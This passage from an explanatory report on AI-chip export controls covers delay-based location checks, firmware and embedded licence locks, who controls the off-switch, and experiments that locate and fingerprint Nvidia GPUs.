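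Part of the delay comes from indirect routes. Brass and Aarne describe data travelling from Moscow to New York by way of St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki. The data covered 11,050 km, although the direct distance is about 7,500 km. A verifier who assumed a direct route would draw a circle with a radius of at least 11,050 km, when about 7,500 km would be enough.

A holder can add delay by waiting before passing on a reply. This doesn't help a smuggler prove that a chip is in Malaysia, because it only enlarges the circle in which the chip could be. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that regulators could treat a chip as being in a restricted country unless its replies rule that out. Adding delay would then not help a chip pass the check. But an honest company with a poor connection could also fail, so a failed check can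 justify further questions but not an accusation.

Repeated measurements reduce these false alarms. Congestion varies, and every reply gives a valid limit on the chip's distance, so the verifier can keep the fastest one. An unsigned paper also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, based partly on interviews with seven professors, proposes about 20 measurements in a row and further rounds over hours or days before anyone treats a chip as suspicious. However, the fastest reply only limits where the chip could have been at that moment, and the holder could move it later.

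*AI Compute governance: Verifying AI chip location* proposes measuring congestion separately, by timing an ordinary, unsigned reply from the chip's reported internet address as well as the signed one. If a computer at that address were forwarding requests to a chip elsewhere, only the signed reply would take longer, and the difference would show up even on a busy network. The post acknowledges that a holder could slow down the ordinary replies too. Comparing them with replies from neighbouring addresses might reveal this.

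A verifier can show that a chip is outside China with a single fast reply to one landmark whose circle doesn't reach China. Finding a chip that could be anywhere takes landmarks in several directions, and the chip must be in the area where all their circles overlap. That area is small only if the replies are fast, and someone hiding the chip can delay them. A smuggler in Shanghai who delays every reply will fail a test of whether the chip is outside China, but can also keep the verifier from finding it. Ye and colleagues tested both uses on ordinary internet devices and likewise concluded that their method was mainly useful for disproving claimed locations.

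If a company says its chips are in Malaysia, an export enforcement agency needs to know only whether they could be in China. It can send someone to ask about any that could be there.

### Where the landmarks have to be

Brass and Aarne's rough condition is that a location is covered if the nearest restricted place is farther away than the limit *D* calculated from the delay. Since the circle is centred on the landmark, it is safe to measure this distance from the landmark, not from where the chip is supposed to be.

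The closer a landmark is to a border, therefore, the closer it must be to the chip. If the border is 900 km from the landmark and the verifier assumes the vacuum speed, the reply must arrive within 6 milliseconds. According to the forum post, on a fairly slow network, where a signal takes 0.03 milliseconds for each kilometre of the round trip, the chip would have to be within 100 km of the landmark.

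This is much harder near a restricted country, as in South Korea. Microsoft has two groups of data centres there, and the post gives a round trip of 10 milliseconds between them. A landmark in Seoul could therefore only place a chip in the south of the country within 1,000 km, even at glass-fibre speed, and that circle reaches Beijing. A chip in Seoul could prove it was outside China by replying in under 3.9 milliseconds. To rule out North Korea, whose border is 38 km away, the reply would have to arrive within 0.38 milliseconds, or 0.25 at the vacuum speed. Signing alone might take longer than that. The problem is milder in Gdansk, which is about 100 km from Kaliningrad.

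Brass and Aarne therefore recommend placing landmarks more densely near restricted countries. North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe would need only a few each, while East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia would need roughly one for each major city or small region. Landmarks inside China would help a verifier locate chips there more precisely, but the Chinese authorities could tamper with them, and a verifier doesn't need them to confirm that a chip is in Japan.

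Delay depends on the quality of the connection as well as the distance. The unsigned paper recommends data centres with direct links to the internet providers that chip owners use, because some cloud companies send traffic through private networks that add delay. Brass and Aarne likewise want as few routers as possible between a landmark and the main cables. Each millisecond saved on the round trip cuts the radius of the circle around an honest owner's chip by 100 km.

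Brass and Aarne estimate that several dozen landmarks would be enough worldwide, and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The chips would probably need only a firmware update, since they can already sign messages. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of such proposals, repeats their landmark and cost estimates.

The cost estimate is tentative. In a footnote, Brass and Aarne allow $1,500 to $3,000 to set up each server and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run it. At those prices, 40 servers would cost between $300,000 and $900,000 over three years, which fits the estimate. Over five years, the upper figure would be about $1.4 million. The prices do not include staff to follow up on chips that fail. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) put the cost of the landmark network much higher,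 at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

The number of landmarks needed depends on the network's task. AI Frontiers reports that fewer than 500 could locate chips around the world with good accuracy. That is perhaps ten times as many as Brass and Aarne propose, but their network only has to show that chips are outside restricted countries.

Avellar and Grunewald point out that a chip can respond to landmarks only once someone has installed it, switched it on and connected it to a network. Adding landmarks would not help locate a chip that is still in its box. A smuggler who diverts a shipment on its way to Malaysia would not have to fake any replies until the first check was due.

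## Designs in which the chip enforces a licence

An exporter can use a location check to learn that a chip may be in the wrong country, but the check doesn't stop the chip from working. If the chip also needed a licence to operate, someone who smuggled it to Shenzhen would have to keep obtaining new licences.

Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed such licences for AI chips in January 2024. Ten days later RAND, an American research institute, published a study of the same idea. James Petrie, a researcher at the Future of Life Institute, has since worked out two designs in more detail. One would add the licence check to the firmware of existing chips, and the other would build thousands of small locks into future chips.

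### A security module on every data-centre chip

CNAS produced the 2024 report with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The report starts from the premise that export controls have to cover many countries and buyers to work, which reduces American firms' sales and encourages foreign companies to avoid American parts. If a chip could enforce conditions after its sale, the US government might be able to approve buyers it would otherwise refuse.

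Aarne, Fist and Withers propose that every high-performance data-centre chip have a hardened security module, a part dedicated to security and protected against tampering. The module would check that the chip's firmware and software were genuine and up to date. Where the rules required a licence, it would also check that the chip had a current licence issued for that chip alone. If either check failed, the module would block the chip from operating.

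Attestation can reveal outdated firmware, but a holder who benefits from a flaw in the old firmware has no reason to update it. With the module, the holder would have to install the fix or lose use of the chip. The US government could also change the rules on chips it had already approved for export by having the maker issue new software.

Verification only provides information, such as which data went into a training run, and a user with something to hide can decline to take part. With licensing, the regulator could respond by withholding the next licence if the user refused a legally required check, or if the regulator found that the owner had acquired the chip in violation of an export agreement.

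Much of the necessary technology already exists. Aarne, Fist and Withers found many of the features on chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, a CNAS working paper by Fist, Burga and Chilukuri (December 2024), reports that Nvidia's data-centre chips have firmware checks, a trusted execution environment, and counters for arithmetic operations and for the use of memory and connections. These counters could serve as a licence meter.

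The chips mainly lack protection against physical attacks, and they would also need a licence check. Aarne, Fist and Withers expected that closing most of the gaps would take moderate effort, and considered physical security the hardest part. They estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and 4 years of technical work.

If the work had begun when the report came out, it would have finished between mid-2025 and early 2028. This estimate covers only development. Manufacturers would then have to produce the new chips and customers replace their old ones, which would also take years.

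The authors therefore recommend introducing the system in stages:

1. A firmware update adds an early form of operating licence to chips that companies already plan to export to countries with a high risk of diversion. The chip's licence is tied to the terms of the export licence.
2. The next chips are tamper-evident, for places that inspectors can visit.
3. Later generations move towards being tamper-proof, which reduces the need for inspections.

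At each stage the Commerce Department could allow sales to riskier destinations, depending on which protections a chip had. The government would also need a way to track who owns the chips. It would not have to use the licences immediately, because the installed modules could stay off until a threat justified switching them on.

The report's first recommendation is an executive order to set up a working group under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards. The group's task would be to get these mechanisms into every export-controlled data-centre chip. NIST would also help fund research outside the chip companies, for instance on tamper-proof enclosures.

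One proposal for funding the companies' own research is "advance export market commitments". The Commerce Department would promise chip firms access to particular foreign markets if they built in specified security features. For example, it could promise not to extend controls to new countries, or to relax its policy of normally refusing licences for lower-risk customers in China. This would cost no public money, because the reward is revenue that the controls would otherwise prevent. But the promise would be worth little if the government opened the same markets without asking for the features.

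The remaining recommendations concern testing and cooperation. The government should hire or reward people to look for weaknesses, starting with a public prize for finding security flaws in today's AI chips. It should agree standards with allies in the supply chain, especially Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. Chip firms should start early, since those with working features would be the first to benefit from easier exports.

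### How a chip renews its licence

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) gives the most detailed public account of how a licence is renewed. In this design, a licence is a small signed file that allows one particular chip to run for a set number of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor's work. The paper's example allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which an H100 running at about 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in roughly a week.

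Suppose that the H100 in the Malaysian data centre needs a new licence.

1. The data centre sends the chip's identifier to the regulator. The regulator can also ask who owns the chip, where it is and what it is for. A web form or even an email would do.
2. The regulator decides whether the owner may use the chip. If so, it writes a licence containing the chip's identifier, a number of cycles and a new licence number, and signs the file with its secret key. The chip's maker can deliver the file through its existing servers.
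3. The data centre loads the licence into the chip's memory, ideally with a few spares.
4. When the chip starts up, or when its previous allowance runs out, its firmware looks for an unused licence. The identifier has to match the chip, so that an owner can't use one licence on thousands of chips. The licence number has to be higher than any the chip has used before. The firmware also checks that the allowance is reasonable, and uses the regulator's public key to check the signature.
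5. The chip records the licence number, so that the licence won't work again, and adds the new cycles to its allowance.
6. The chip works normally while a meter counts the allowance down.
7. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it sends an error message and does no more computing until it gets one.

In step 5, the chip has to keep its record where the owner can't rewrite it. Petrie suggests fuses that the chip can burn only once, like those chips use to block old firmware. A chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. If it had 100, burned one for each licence and had to last five years, each licence would need to cover about 18 days.

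A chip without suitable memory could instead generate a request containing new random data every time it starts. The regulator would sign each request, and the random data would prevent reuse of an old signature, as in attestation.

Petrie chose clock cycles partly because every AI chip can count them. Many chips also have several clocks, and comparing the clocks could reveal tampering with one. Cycles are a crude measure of use, since a chip uses them at the same rate whether it is training a model or forecasting the weather. But the design only has to turn the chip on or off.

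A licence measured in cycles has no expiry date. A chip in a warehouse uses none of its allowance, so an owner could save up licences and keep running the chip after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie proposes that the regulator demand a signed report that the chip has used its earlier licences before the regulator issues more.

The CNAS working paper also allows for licences that run out after a fixed time. These would expire even while the chip sat in a warehouse, but the chip would need a clock that kept running without mains power and that the owner couldn't turn back. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists real-time clocks and a secure power source among the components such mechanisms may need.

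### When no licence arrives

A chip's owner controls its connection to the outside world and could block a remote signal to stop. For this reason, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls an expiring licence the only reliable remote off-switch. Without a new licence, the chip stops when the old one expires, even in a shielded room with no internet connection.

Chip-enforced licences are useful mainly in places where the regulator can't send someone to disconnect the power. A government that controls the building doesn't need them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that someone can simply unplug a data centre, though this also stops any other work done there.

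If the regulator refuses to renew a licence, the chip keeps working until it has used up its current allowance and any spare licences. Stopping an H100 that has just started its only licence, for 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, could therefore take about a week, or longer if the owner left the chip switched off for part of that time. Shorter licences would let the regulator stop chips sooner, but would also leave honest owners less time to deal with a late renewal.

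The regulator has to know when to refuse a licence. The broker behind the Malaysian shell company could apply for licences in the company's name and forward the files to Shenzhen, where the chips would accept them because the signatures would be valid. Petrie relies on inspections to catch this. If an inspector visits the data centre and the chips are missing, the regulator stops issuing licences for them.

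Delay-based location checks could help decide remotely whether to renew a chip's licence. A chip that failed to show that it was outside China might not get its next licence until the owner had explained why. The CNAS working paper recommends combining licences with this kind of verification. It also describes a chip that times its own signals to a landmark and slows itself down if it can't rule out being in a restricted country, but notes that this would require much stronger security on the chip.

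A broken connection is a greater concern for honest owners, but Petrie's firmware design can tolerate one because the chip can store spare licences. Even a data centre that deliberately keeps its chips off the internet can get licences by collecting the chips' identifiers, sending them to the regulator from another computer and carrying the licences back. A power cut would waste the rest of the current licence, but the chip could start again with a spare.

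*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes chips with locks that reset their allowance to zero when the power goes off. Each lock then requires a licence that matches a new random number, so a licence obtained before the power cut won't work. If a storm cut off both the power and the internet connection, the chips could not resume work when the power returned until somebody had carried their licence requests out and brought licences back. Petrie suggests licences lasting several days, which would help only if the chips stayed on, and satellite links or physical delivery for emergencies.

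### From firmware to thousands of locks

In October 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for hardware that could limit the training of large AI models and said it might exempt chips with such hardware from some export controls. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues (2024), responds to that request. According to the abstract reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the 81-page paper considers which policy aims the mechanisms could serve, how people might attack them and what protections could help.

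The CNAS working paper discusses two mechanisms. The first is the operating licence, which it calls "offline licensing". The second is the "fixed set", which limits how many chips can exchange data at high speed. A buyer could use the chips separately or in small groups but could not join thousands of them into a supercomputer for training a leading model. To enforce the limit, each chip could keep a list of approved chips and refuse fast connections to any others, or the chips could count how many were on the network and slow down if there were too many.

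A fixed set would not need regular renewals, so an honest buyer's chips would not stop working if a renewal message failed to arrive. But it would do less against smuggling, since the chips would still work in China in small groups.

Kulp and colleagues did not expect the metering to slow chips any more than the counters Nvidia already uses do. They thought the most important attacks to stop were easy ones that work on thousands of chips. A laboratory that spends weeks unlocking one H100 gains the use of only that chip, but a flaw that anyone can exploit by loading a file could unlock a whole smuggled shipment.

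Petrie's firmware design leaves some risk of the slow kind of attack in return for faster deployment. He estimated that a chip company could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, and be ready to deploy it within a year. The design would take up no extra space on the chip. He thought it would probably be simpler to build than Nvidia's 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining, because the firmware would not have to distinguish between kinds of computation.

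The estimate is rough because the relevant details of AI chips are not public. Petrie inferred from an Nvidia product document that the H100 has the essential features. The document mentions protection against old firmware, which requires secure memory, but does not state how much of that memory is free for recording licences.

Nvidia could install the new firmware on new chips at the factory. Updating chips already sold would be harder, because their owners would be installing a lock on their own property. Petrie suggests making the update a legal requirement where possible, or a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases. These measures would have little influence on a smuggler whose chips are already in China, who could keep running the old firmware, which has no licence check.

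A flaw in a signed version of the firmware would be just as hard to correct. Nvidia could release a fix, but a holder who had used the flaw to escape the licence check would no longer need a licence, and so would have no reason to install the fix. Chris Rohlf, a security researcher, made a broader version of this criticism of the RAND and CNAS proposals. He argued that firmware is cheaper and more flexible than special hardware, but that protected environments on existing processors have repeatedly had ordinary software bugs, and that a government could probably extract the code and search it for more (Rohlf 2024). An attack that exploits a bug on one chip would work on every chip with the same bug.

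Petrie's later design is meant to make an attacker do a lot of work on every chip. It spreads thousands of "security blocks" among the circuits that do the calculations. Each block is a separate lock with its own allowance, and each performs a small but necessary part of the chip's ordinary work. For example, a block might send data left or right according to its address. Without a licence, the block stops doing this and the chip produces wrong results.

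To renew its licence, each block generates a random 128-bit number. The chip collects the numbers and the owner passes them to the authoriser, who signs a separate licence for each. The block checks the signature against a public key hardwired into its circuits. The block holds no secret, so the chip contains nothing an attacker could extract and use to forge licences.

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie mainly considers an attack by a secret private project with a $1 billion budget that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Resisting a government that openly attacks the chips is a more ambitious aim, especially since that government might have helped design or make them.

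The locks would need little space. Petrie estimates that one block takes about 40,000 transistors, mostly for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would take 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. He added up the sizes of known circuits and did not lay out a chip. The estimate leaves out the wiring that would carry requests and licences to and from the blocks, and he acknowledges that placing so many could complicate the physical design.

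Petrie estimates that the requests from one chip come to about 10 kilobytes, and notes that secure data centres may worry about letting even that much out, since someone could hide stolen information in it. His estimate fits a chip with about 600 blocks, each producing a 16-byte random number. A chip with 10,000 blocks would produce 160 kilobytes.

Rohlf's criticism still applies to a chip with ten thousand copies of one circuit, because every copy would contain the same design mistake. Petrie therefore proposes putting several independently designed kinds of block on each chip, with different methods of checking a licence, including one that uses no cryptography. This would make a single fatal flaw less likely, but the maker would have to test more designs and could accidentally lock out a legitimate owner in more ways.

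| Design | What enforces the rule | Main protection | Cost | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aarne, Fist and Withers | A hardened module on each chip | Against old firmware and unlicensed use | 18 months to 4 years of development | An example architecture |
| Kulp and colleagues | A metered licence, or a limit on fast connections | Against unlicensed use, or use in large clusters | Little extra overhead for metering | A concept and threat analysis |
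| Petrie (2024) | Firmware on existing chips | Against thieves and smugglers who can't attack the hardware | About 6 months of development, no chip area | A written design |
| Petrie (2025) | Thousands of blocks within the chip | Against well-funded physical attacks on many chips | About 0.5 percent of an H100's transistors, and a new generation of chips | A written design |

Neither of Petrie's papers reports a prototype. In at least one demonstration of a related idea, in November 2023, the Future of Life Institute and the start-up Mithril Security showed what an Intel security module could do, according to a press article posted by CNAS (2024). Some companies sell processors with features that they can switch on or off by licence, but those licences protect the seller's revenue and do not have to withstand attacks by a foreign government.

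A written design can show that the steps fit together and that the necessary circuits are small enough. It can also expose mistakes early, such as a licence that an owner could use twice. But the strength of a lock depends on details that exist only in a finished chip, and no one can say how long it would last until people have tried to break it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) observes that makers of high-performance chips seldom seem to let leading outside experts attack their designs. Fixing a serious flaw discovered after the chips had gone on sale could mean replacing millions of them.

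Rohlf adds that even a perfect lock would achieve little if buyers could get equally powerful chips without one. Aarne, Fist and Withers thought a few allied countries could prevent this, because the supply chain for the most advanced chips runs through them. That argument weakens as China's own chips improve.

### Who would control the off-switch

The main objection to licences is that whoever issues them could misuse that power. A government that can stop smuggled chips can also stop legally bought ones, perhaps to punish a company that has criticised it or to put pressure on another country during a trade dispute. Anyone who stole the signing key could issue unlimited licences. Someone who destroyed every copy of the key could do more damage, because chips with the matching public key wired into them would stop permanently once their allowances ran out.

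Distrust of such mechanisms has a precedent in the US National Security Agency's Clipper chip. It was supposed to make communications more secure, but it contained a back door that gave government officials access to private data. The CNAS working paper cites Clipper as an example of what to avoid and argues that well-designed mechanisms need no secret monitoring.

This power could also extend beyond export controls. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using the same kind of licence to pause AI development. Renewals would normally be automatic, but governments or an international body could withhold them if the risks became too high. Supporters of such a pause would see this as a reason to build the locks, but a company deciding whether to spend billions of dollars on the chips would have reason to worry about who controls the renewals.

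Fist, Burga and Chilukuri reply that a licence doesn't have to give anyone the ability to shut down a chip at will, and that they don't advocate such a power. An owner can rely on a valid licence until it expires, which protects against sudden decisions, and a licence lasting a year would leave time to go to court. Shorter licences are more useful in an emergency but protect owners less, because refusing to renew a licence that lasts a week would have nearly the same effect as a remote shutdown.

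A second reply is to divide the power. Petrie would let chip makers deliver the licence files but not decide who gets them, because they have a commercial interest in approving their own customers. He also suggests that each licence should need signatures from several regulators, or from some fraction of those regulators, such as two-thirds. The CNAS working paper, drawing on Kulp and colleagues, would require agreement from companies as well as governments.

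Requiring several regulators to sign a licence protects well against key theft. If six of nine must sign, a thief needs six keys. But the requirement protects owners from an unjust refusal only if the threshold is low enough. When six of nine must sign, four regulators can shut down a chip by refusing to sign, and when all nine must sign, any one of them can. A lower threshold makes it harder to cut off an honest owner but easier to license a smuggler.

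The choice of signers matters as much as the number. Nine American agencies that answer to the same president would do little to reassure the operator of a data centre in Malaysia. A group that included Malaysia's government might reassure the operator, but the United States would then share control over its own export policy.

Petrie's later paper recommends storing the signing keys in tamper-resistant devices, backing them up in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one stolen key would not unlock every chip. In the embedded design, the maker can't replace a public key after manufacture, so chips from an affected batch would accept the thief's licences permanently unless their blocks also required a signature made with a key that was still safe.

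Another way to limit abuse is to remove the issuer's discretion. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* contrasts licences, which can single out one owner, with rules that apply equally to every device. A cap on the size of a training run, for example, would bind everyone, so whoever set it could not easily use it against a particular company. But a common rule can't stop a chip from working because of something the chip can't detect, such as its sale to a smuggler. Export enforcement depends on such facts, so it would still need someone with the power to refuse a particular buyer.

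That power could drive customers away. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* questions whether controls built into chips would preserve foreign trust in American technology. Its examples of what the Chip Security Act could require are export certificates, periodic location checks and software authentication. None of these would by itself switch off a chip.

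## Experiments on locating and identifying chips

A small team of engineers has run a delay-based location check on an Nvidia H100, and researchers have distinguished 24 chips of the same model by tiny differences in their hardware. Neither test involved anyone trying to cheat, as a smuggler would.

### The H100 prototype

The prototype existed by July 2025. *The Chip Security Act* (2025), a post by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, describes the prototype's builders only as a small team of data centre security experts. The team used off-the-shelf software and said that a few general software engineers had put the prototype together in a few weeks. According to Transformer, the landmarks were servers on Google Cloud Run, which runs customers' programs on Google's computers, so the team didn't have to install its own servers.

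Neither account gives the number of chips tested, their distance from the landmarks or the error in the results, so they don't establish how accurate the check is. Avellar and Grunewald, who rate delay-based checks as highly effective, call the prototype "rudimentary". It is still evidence that an H100 can take part in a location check without new hardware. Nvidia has since demonstrated its own location software privately, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*.

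A location check also has to show that the GPU itself answered. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper with no named author, explains that most AI chips can't run the check themselves, so a CPU has to do it for them. The CPU should pass on only messages that the GPU has signed. If the CPU could answer alone, a smuggler could leave it in Malaysia and send the GPU to Shenzhen. Neither account of the prototype makes clear whether the H100 signed every timed reply.

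### How accurately delay locates a machine

Researchers have used delay to locate internet devices since at least 2001. They usually want a good estimate of a device's location rather than a guaranteed maximum distance, so they first measure how delay relates to distance on real networks. *GeoFINDR* (2025), a study of how to check the location of cloud servers, describes an early system that timed signals between computers on PlanetLab, a research network. The system fitted a straight line to the results and used it to convert a new delay into a distance. Such a line gives only the usual distance for a given delay, so a machine with a fast private cable could be farther away than the line predicts.

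The unsigned paper cites two more recent results. Katharina Kohls and Claudia Diaz (2022) achieved a median error of under 100 km in Europe, using 80 landmarks from a network of about 3,500 computers. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), by Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, reached similar precision in the United States with 450 landmarks. Neither result comes from Southeast Asia, where the Malaysian shell company operated. The unsigned paper acknowledges that accuracy depends on the local network and still needs testing in the countries concerned.

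Supporters of the Chip Security Act quote similar figures. The Foundation for American Innovation gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles (97 km), and CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* gives about 50 miles. Neither attributes its figure to the H100 prototype, and the Foundation's is so close to Kohls and Diaz's result that it may come from there. The Foundation says this is precise enough to identify the right country almost every time, but half of the errors are larger than the median and could be much larger. In Gdansk, roughly 65 km from the nearest Russian territory, even a typical error could put a chip in the wrong country.

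A data centre with an unwilling holder is also harder to measure than a computer taking part in a study. Its firewall will normally block timing requests unless the holder lets them through, and the holder can delay the replies. *BFT-PoLoc* warns that traditional methods focus on reducing random noise and are very vulnerable to deliberate cheating. Its own method is designed for blockchain networks, some of which give members a reason to lie by paying them to be in a particular place. The method adds digital signatures to the timing messages and can tolerate a large share of dishonest participants. However, it proves only the location of an internet address, so a smuggler can move the chip and leave an ordinary computer at that address.

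Even when nobody cheats, the result depends on whose servers do the timing. The forum post *AI compute governance* reports delays from British Columbia to Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, measured in September 2024. The delays to Microsoft's cloud were several times longer. Its data centres with the shortest delays were in the western United States, but the maximum distance calculated from its response times reached across the Pacific.

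Alpay and Alpay measured the locations of rented machines with AI chips. In one test, a machine that was supposed to be in Sofia timed replies from 30 servers at known locations. In two later tests, they used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices, to time replies from a B200 machine and a V100 machine. This was an improvement because the rented machine no longer did the timing. It could still have delayed its replies, but that would only have increased the maximum distances calculated from them.

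| Machine | Devices with usable timings | Smallest distance limit | Distance from the claimed site |
|---|---|---|---|
| In Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | not given |
| With a V100 | 167 | 298 km | within 270 km |
| With a B200 | 168 | 79 km | within 44 km |

The B200 result was the most precise because a measuring device was close by, closer than any was to the V100. The fastest reply to that device took 0.79 milliseconds, which means the B200 was at most 79 km away from it. Another device reported a reply too fast to be possible from its registered location, so the researchers discarded that measurement.

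The last column shows how far each calculated position was from the data centre the provider named. This distance is the error only if the provider told the truth. It probably did here, but an export agency would want to check that.

Alpay and Alpay also tested whether the timings could rule out false locations. In the Sofia test, the timings ruled out nine but not Reykjavik. The paper gives the total as 11 in its text but lists only ten in its table. Each of the nine was over 3,000 km outside at least one of the circles, so this was an easy test. The B200 and V100 timings ruled out all 11. With a 79 km circle, the B200 test could also have ruled out much nearer places.

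### Telling one chip from another

No two chips are manufactured exactly alike. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) showed that a website could use these differences to track people. A graphics processor contains many small processing units that work in parallel. The program had them produce a drawing, with one unit given a slow task and the others quick ones, and timed the whole drawing. It repeated this for each unit in turn, and the list of times was the hardware fingerprint.

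In the laboratory, the fingerprint helped distinguish computers with identical hardware and software. The researchers then tested it for several months on more than 2,500 devices belonging to volunteers. Adding it to an existing tracking method increased the median tracking time by up to two-thirds. The measurements were noisy, partly because other programs were also using the processor.

Alpay and Alpay applied a related idea to rented GPUs. Their program measures how many clock cycles each processing unit needs to fetch data from different parts of the memory, and arranges the results in a map. A hash of the map goes into a small file, the "topology certificate", together with hashes of the program, its settings and the location measurements. Checking the file does not require a GPU.

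The experiments covered five GPUs: a V100, an H200, a B200 and two smaller Blackwell cards, the RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000. The map was very stable. In measurements taken about once a minute while the RTX 5090 ran at full load for six hours, the typical variation was 0.09 clock cycles, or 0.025 percent of the average time to fetch data.

The study also reports 100 percent accuracy in telling chips apart, but it compared one RTX 5090 with one RTX PRO 6000, which are different products with 170 and 188 active processing units. Alpay and Alpay say that this comparison does not establish whether the method can distinguish two chips of the same model, and they refer to earlier research on that question. A smuggler who sold one H200 and kept another to answer the checks would be relying on the method being unable to tell the two apart.

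The map is more useful for identifying the type of chip in a machine. In the H200, the processing units fell into two groups of 66, and reading memory on the other group's side took 31 cycles longer. The B200 is made of two joined pieces of silicon, and its units fell into two groups of 74 with a similar delay. The older V100 showed no such division. A customer who paid for a B200 could therefore detect a V100 in its place, even if the provider had changed the model name shown in software.

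### Identifying 24 chips without a key

Tee and Happel (2026) tested chips of the same model, seeking a way to identify a chip even if its holder had extracted the device key. Their program makes a GPU's processing units race to read a shared counter and add one to it. Units that reach the counter earlier read lower numbers, and the usual order differs slightly from chip to chip. The program repeats the race many times and combines the numbers into a fingerprint.

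The program starts from a random number, called a seed, that determines which part of each unit competes and how long it waits before each race. A different seed gives a different fingerprint, so a holder can't pass a new check by replaying an old answer.

Before selling a chip, the maker would register it by running the program with many seeds and storing the resulting fingerprints. For each later check, the verifier would send a seed it had not used before. The chip would run the program and return the fingerprint, which the verifier would compare with those stored for that seed. Tee and Happel measure the difference between two fingerprints by adding up the absolute differences between their corresponding numbers. The stored fingerprint with the smallest total is the match.

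They rented 24 H200s through the cloud marketplace vast.ai and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. For each chip and seed, they used eight runs for registration and the other two as later checks. A single run matched the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, compared with about 4 percent for guessing. When they took the better match from two runs, they identified the right chip every time, with a 95 percent confidence interval that goes down to 98.5 percent.

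This is good evidence that individual H200s differ measurably. In a real check, though, the verifier would already know which H200 was supposed to be responding, and would have to decide whether the fingerprint was close enough to that chip's record. Requiring a very close match would reject some genuine chips because of noise, while a looser requirement might let another H200 pass. Tee and Happel do not report how often either error would happen, and they expect that larger numbers of chips would require more measurements of each chip.

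They also leave open whether a chip's fingerprint stays the same when the chip changes temperature, is shipped, or is switched off and on again. Every exported chip would go through all three between registration and its first check. To handle any drift, they suggest correcting for it or registering each chip under a range of conditions.

Registering enough seeds for five years of monthly checks would also take a maker about 23 minutes per chip, assuming eight runs of 2.9 seconds for each seed, as in the experiment. Registering enough for daily checks would take nearly 12 hours per chip.

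The stored fingerprints would also have to stay secret, because anyone who stole them could look up the right answer to every future check and send it from an ordinary computer. A verifier that uses device keys needs only the public keys, which don't help a forger.

### Combining a fingerprint with a timed reply

Tee and Happel propose timing the fingerprint itself, so that a single reply would show both which chip sent it and how far away that chip could be. But the program takes about 2.9 seconds to run. A 1 percent variation in that time would be 29 milliseconds, which corresponds to 2,900 km at the speed of light in glass fibre, more than the distance from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen.

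A smuggler could exploit this by making the program run faster. Forwarding requests from Kuala Lumpur to an H200 in Shenzhen adds at least 25 milliseconds, so speeding up the program by 0.9 percent could be enough to hide the minimum delay. Tee and Happel note that a holder could do this by improving the program or running the chip above its normal speed. They do not report how much the running time varied in their tests. To keep the uncertainty to 100 km, the verifier would have to know the shortest possible running time to within a millisecond, or about one part in 2,900.

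A program that ran for only a tenth of a second would reduce the uncertainty, because a 1 percent variation in its running time would add only 100 km. But Tee and Happel repeat the race many times because a single result is noisy, so a program 29 times shorter would probably identify chips less reliably. Their experiment therefore supports using fingerprints to identify chips, but not yet to locate them. The running time would not matter to an inspector standing next to the server, who could still use a fingerprint to check that the server contained the registered chip and not a replacement with a copied serial number.

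Alpay and Alpay's certificate doesn't show that the timed replies and the chip's fingerprint came from the same place. In the B200 test, the replies came from an open network port on the rented machine, not from the program that measured the GPU. The certificate stores both results together, but its hashes would only reveal later changes to them. Alpay and Alpay argue that a smuggler couldn't use a stand-in computer to answer the location check, because it couldn't reproduce the fingerprint. But a computer near the claimed site could answer the timing requests while a GPU in another country produced the fingerprint.

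Timing the map would have the same problem as Tee and Happel's program, because one full measurement of the B200 took about 2.5 seconds. The map is also meant to stay the same, so a holder who had recorded it could resend it at the next check unless the verifier changed the measurement each time.

### Testing with an unwilling holder

Small tests on cooperative machines can help find methods that don't work and estimate how often honest owners would fail a check. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, Tee and Happel's single-run error rate of 1.2 percent would produce about 1,200 false alarms in every round of checks. A second run would remove many of them, though nobody knows how many in a fleet that size.

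These tests can't show how often cheating would succeed, because nobody tried to cheat. Tee and Happel matched genuine fingerprints from unmodified chips and did not try to imitate a chip with software. They say it would take repeated rounds of attack and improvement to find out whether someone could. As a precaution, they suggest developing several fingerprinting programs and keeping some in reserve, so that a smuggler who had learned to fake the result of one could not be sure of passing the next check. Alpay and Alpay limit their claims to cooperative hosts.

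CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, cites the H100 prototypes as evidence that location checks are feasible. Trade associations want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" first. A much smaller trial could settle part of this disagreement if it included a team assigned to try to move chips without the verifier detecting it.

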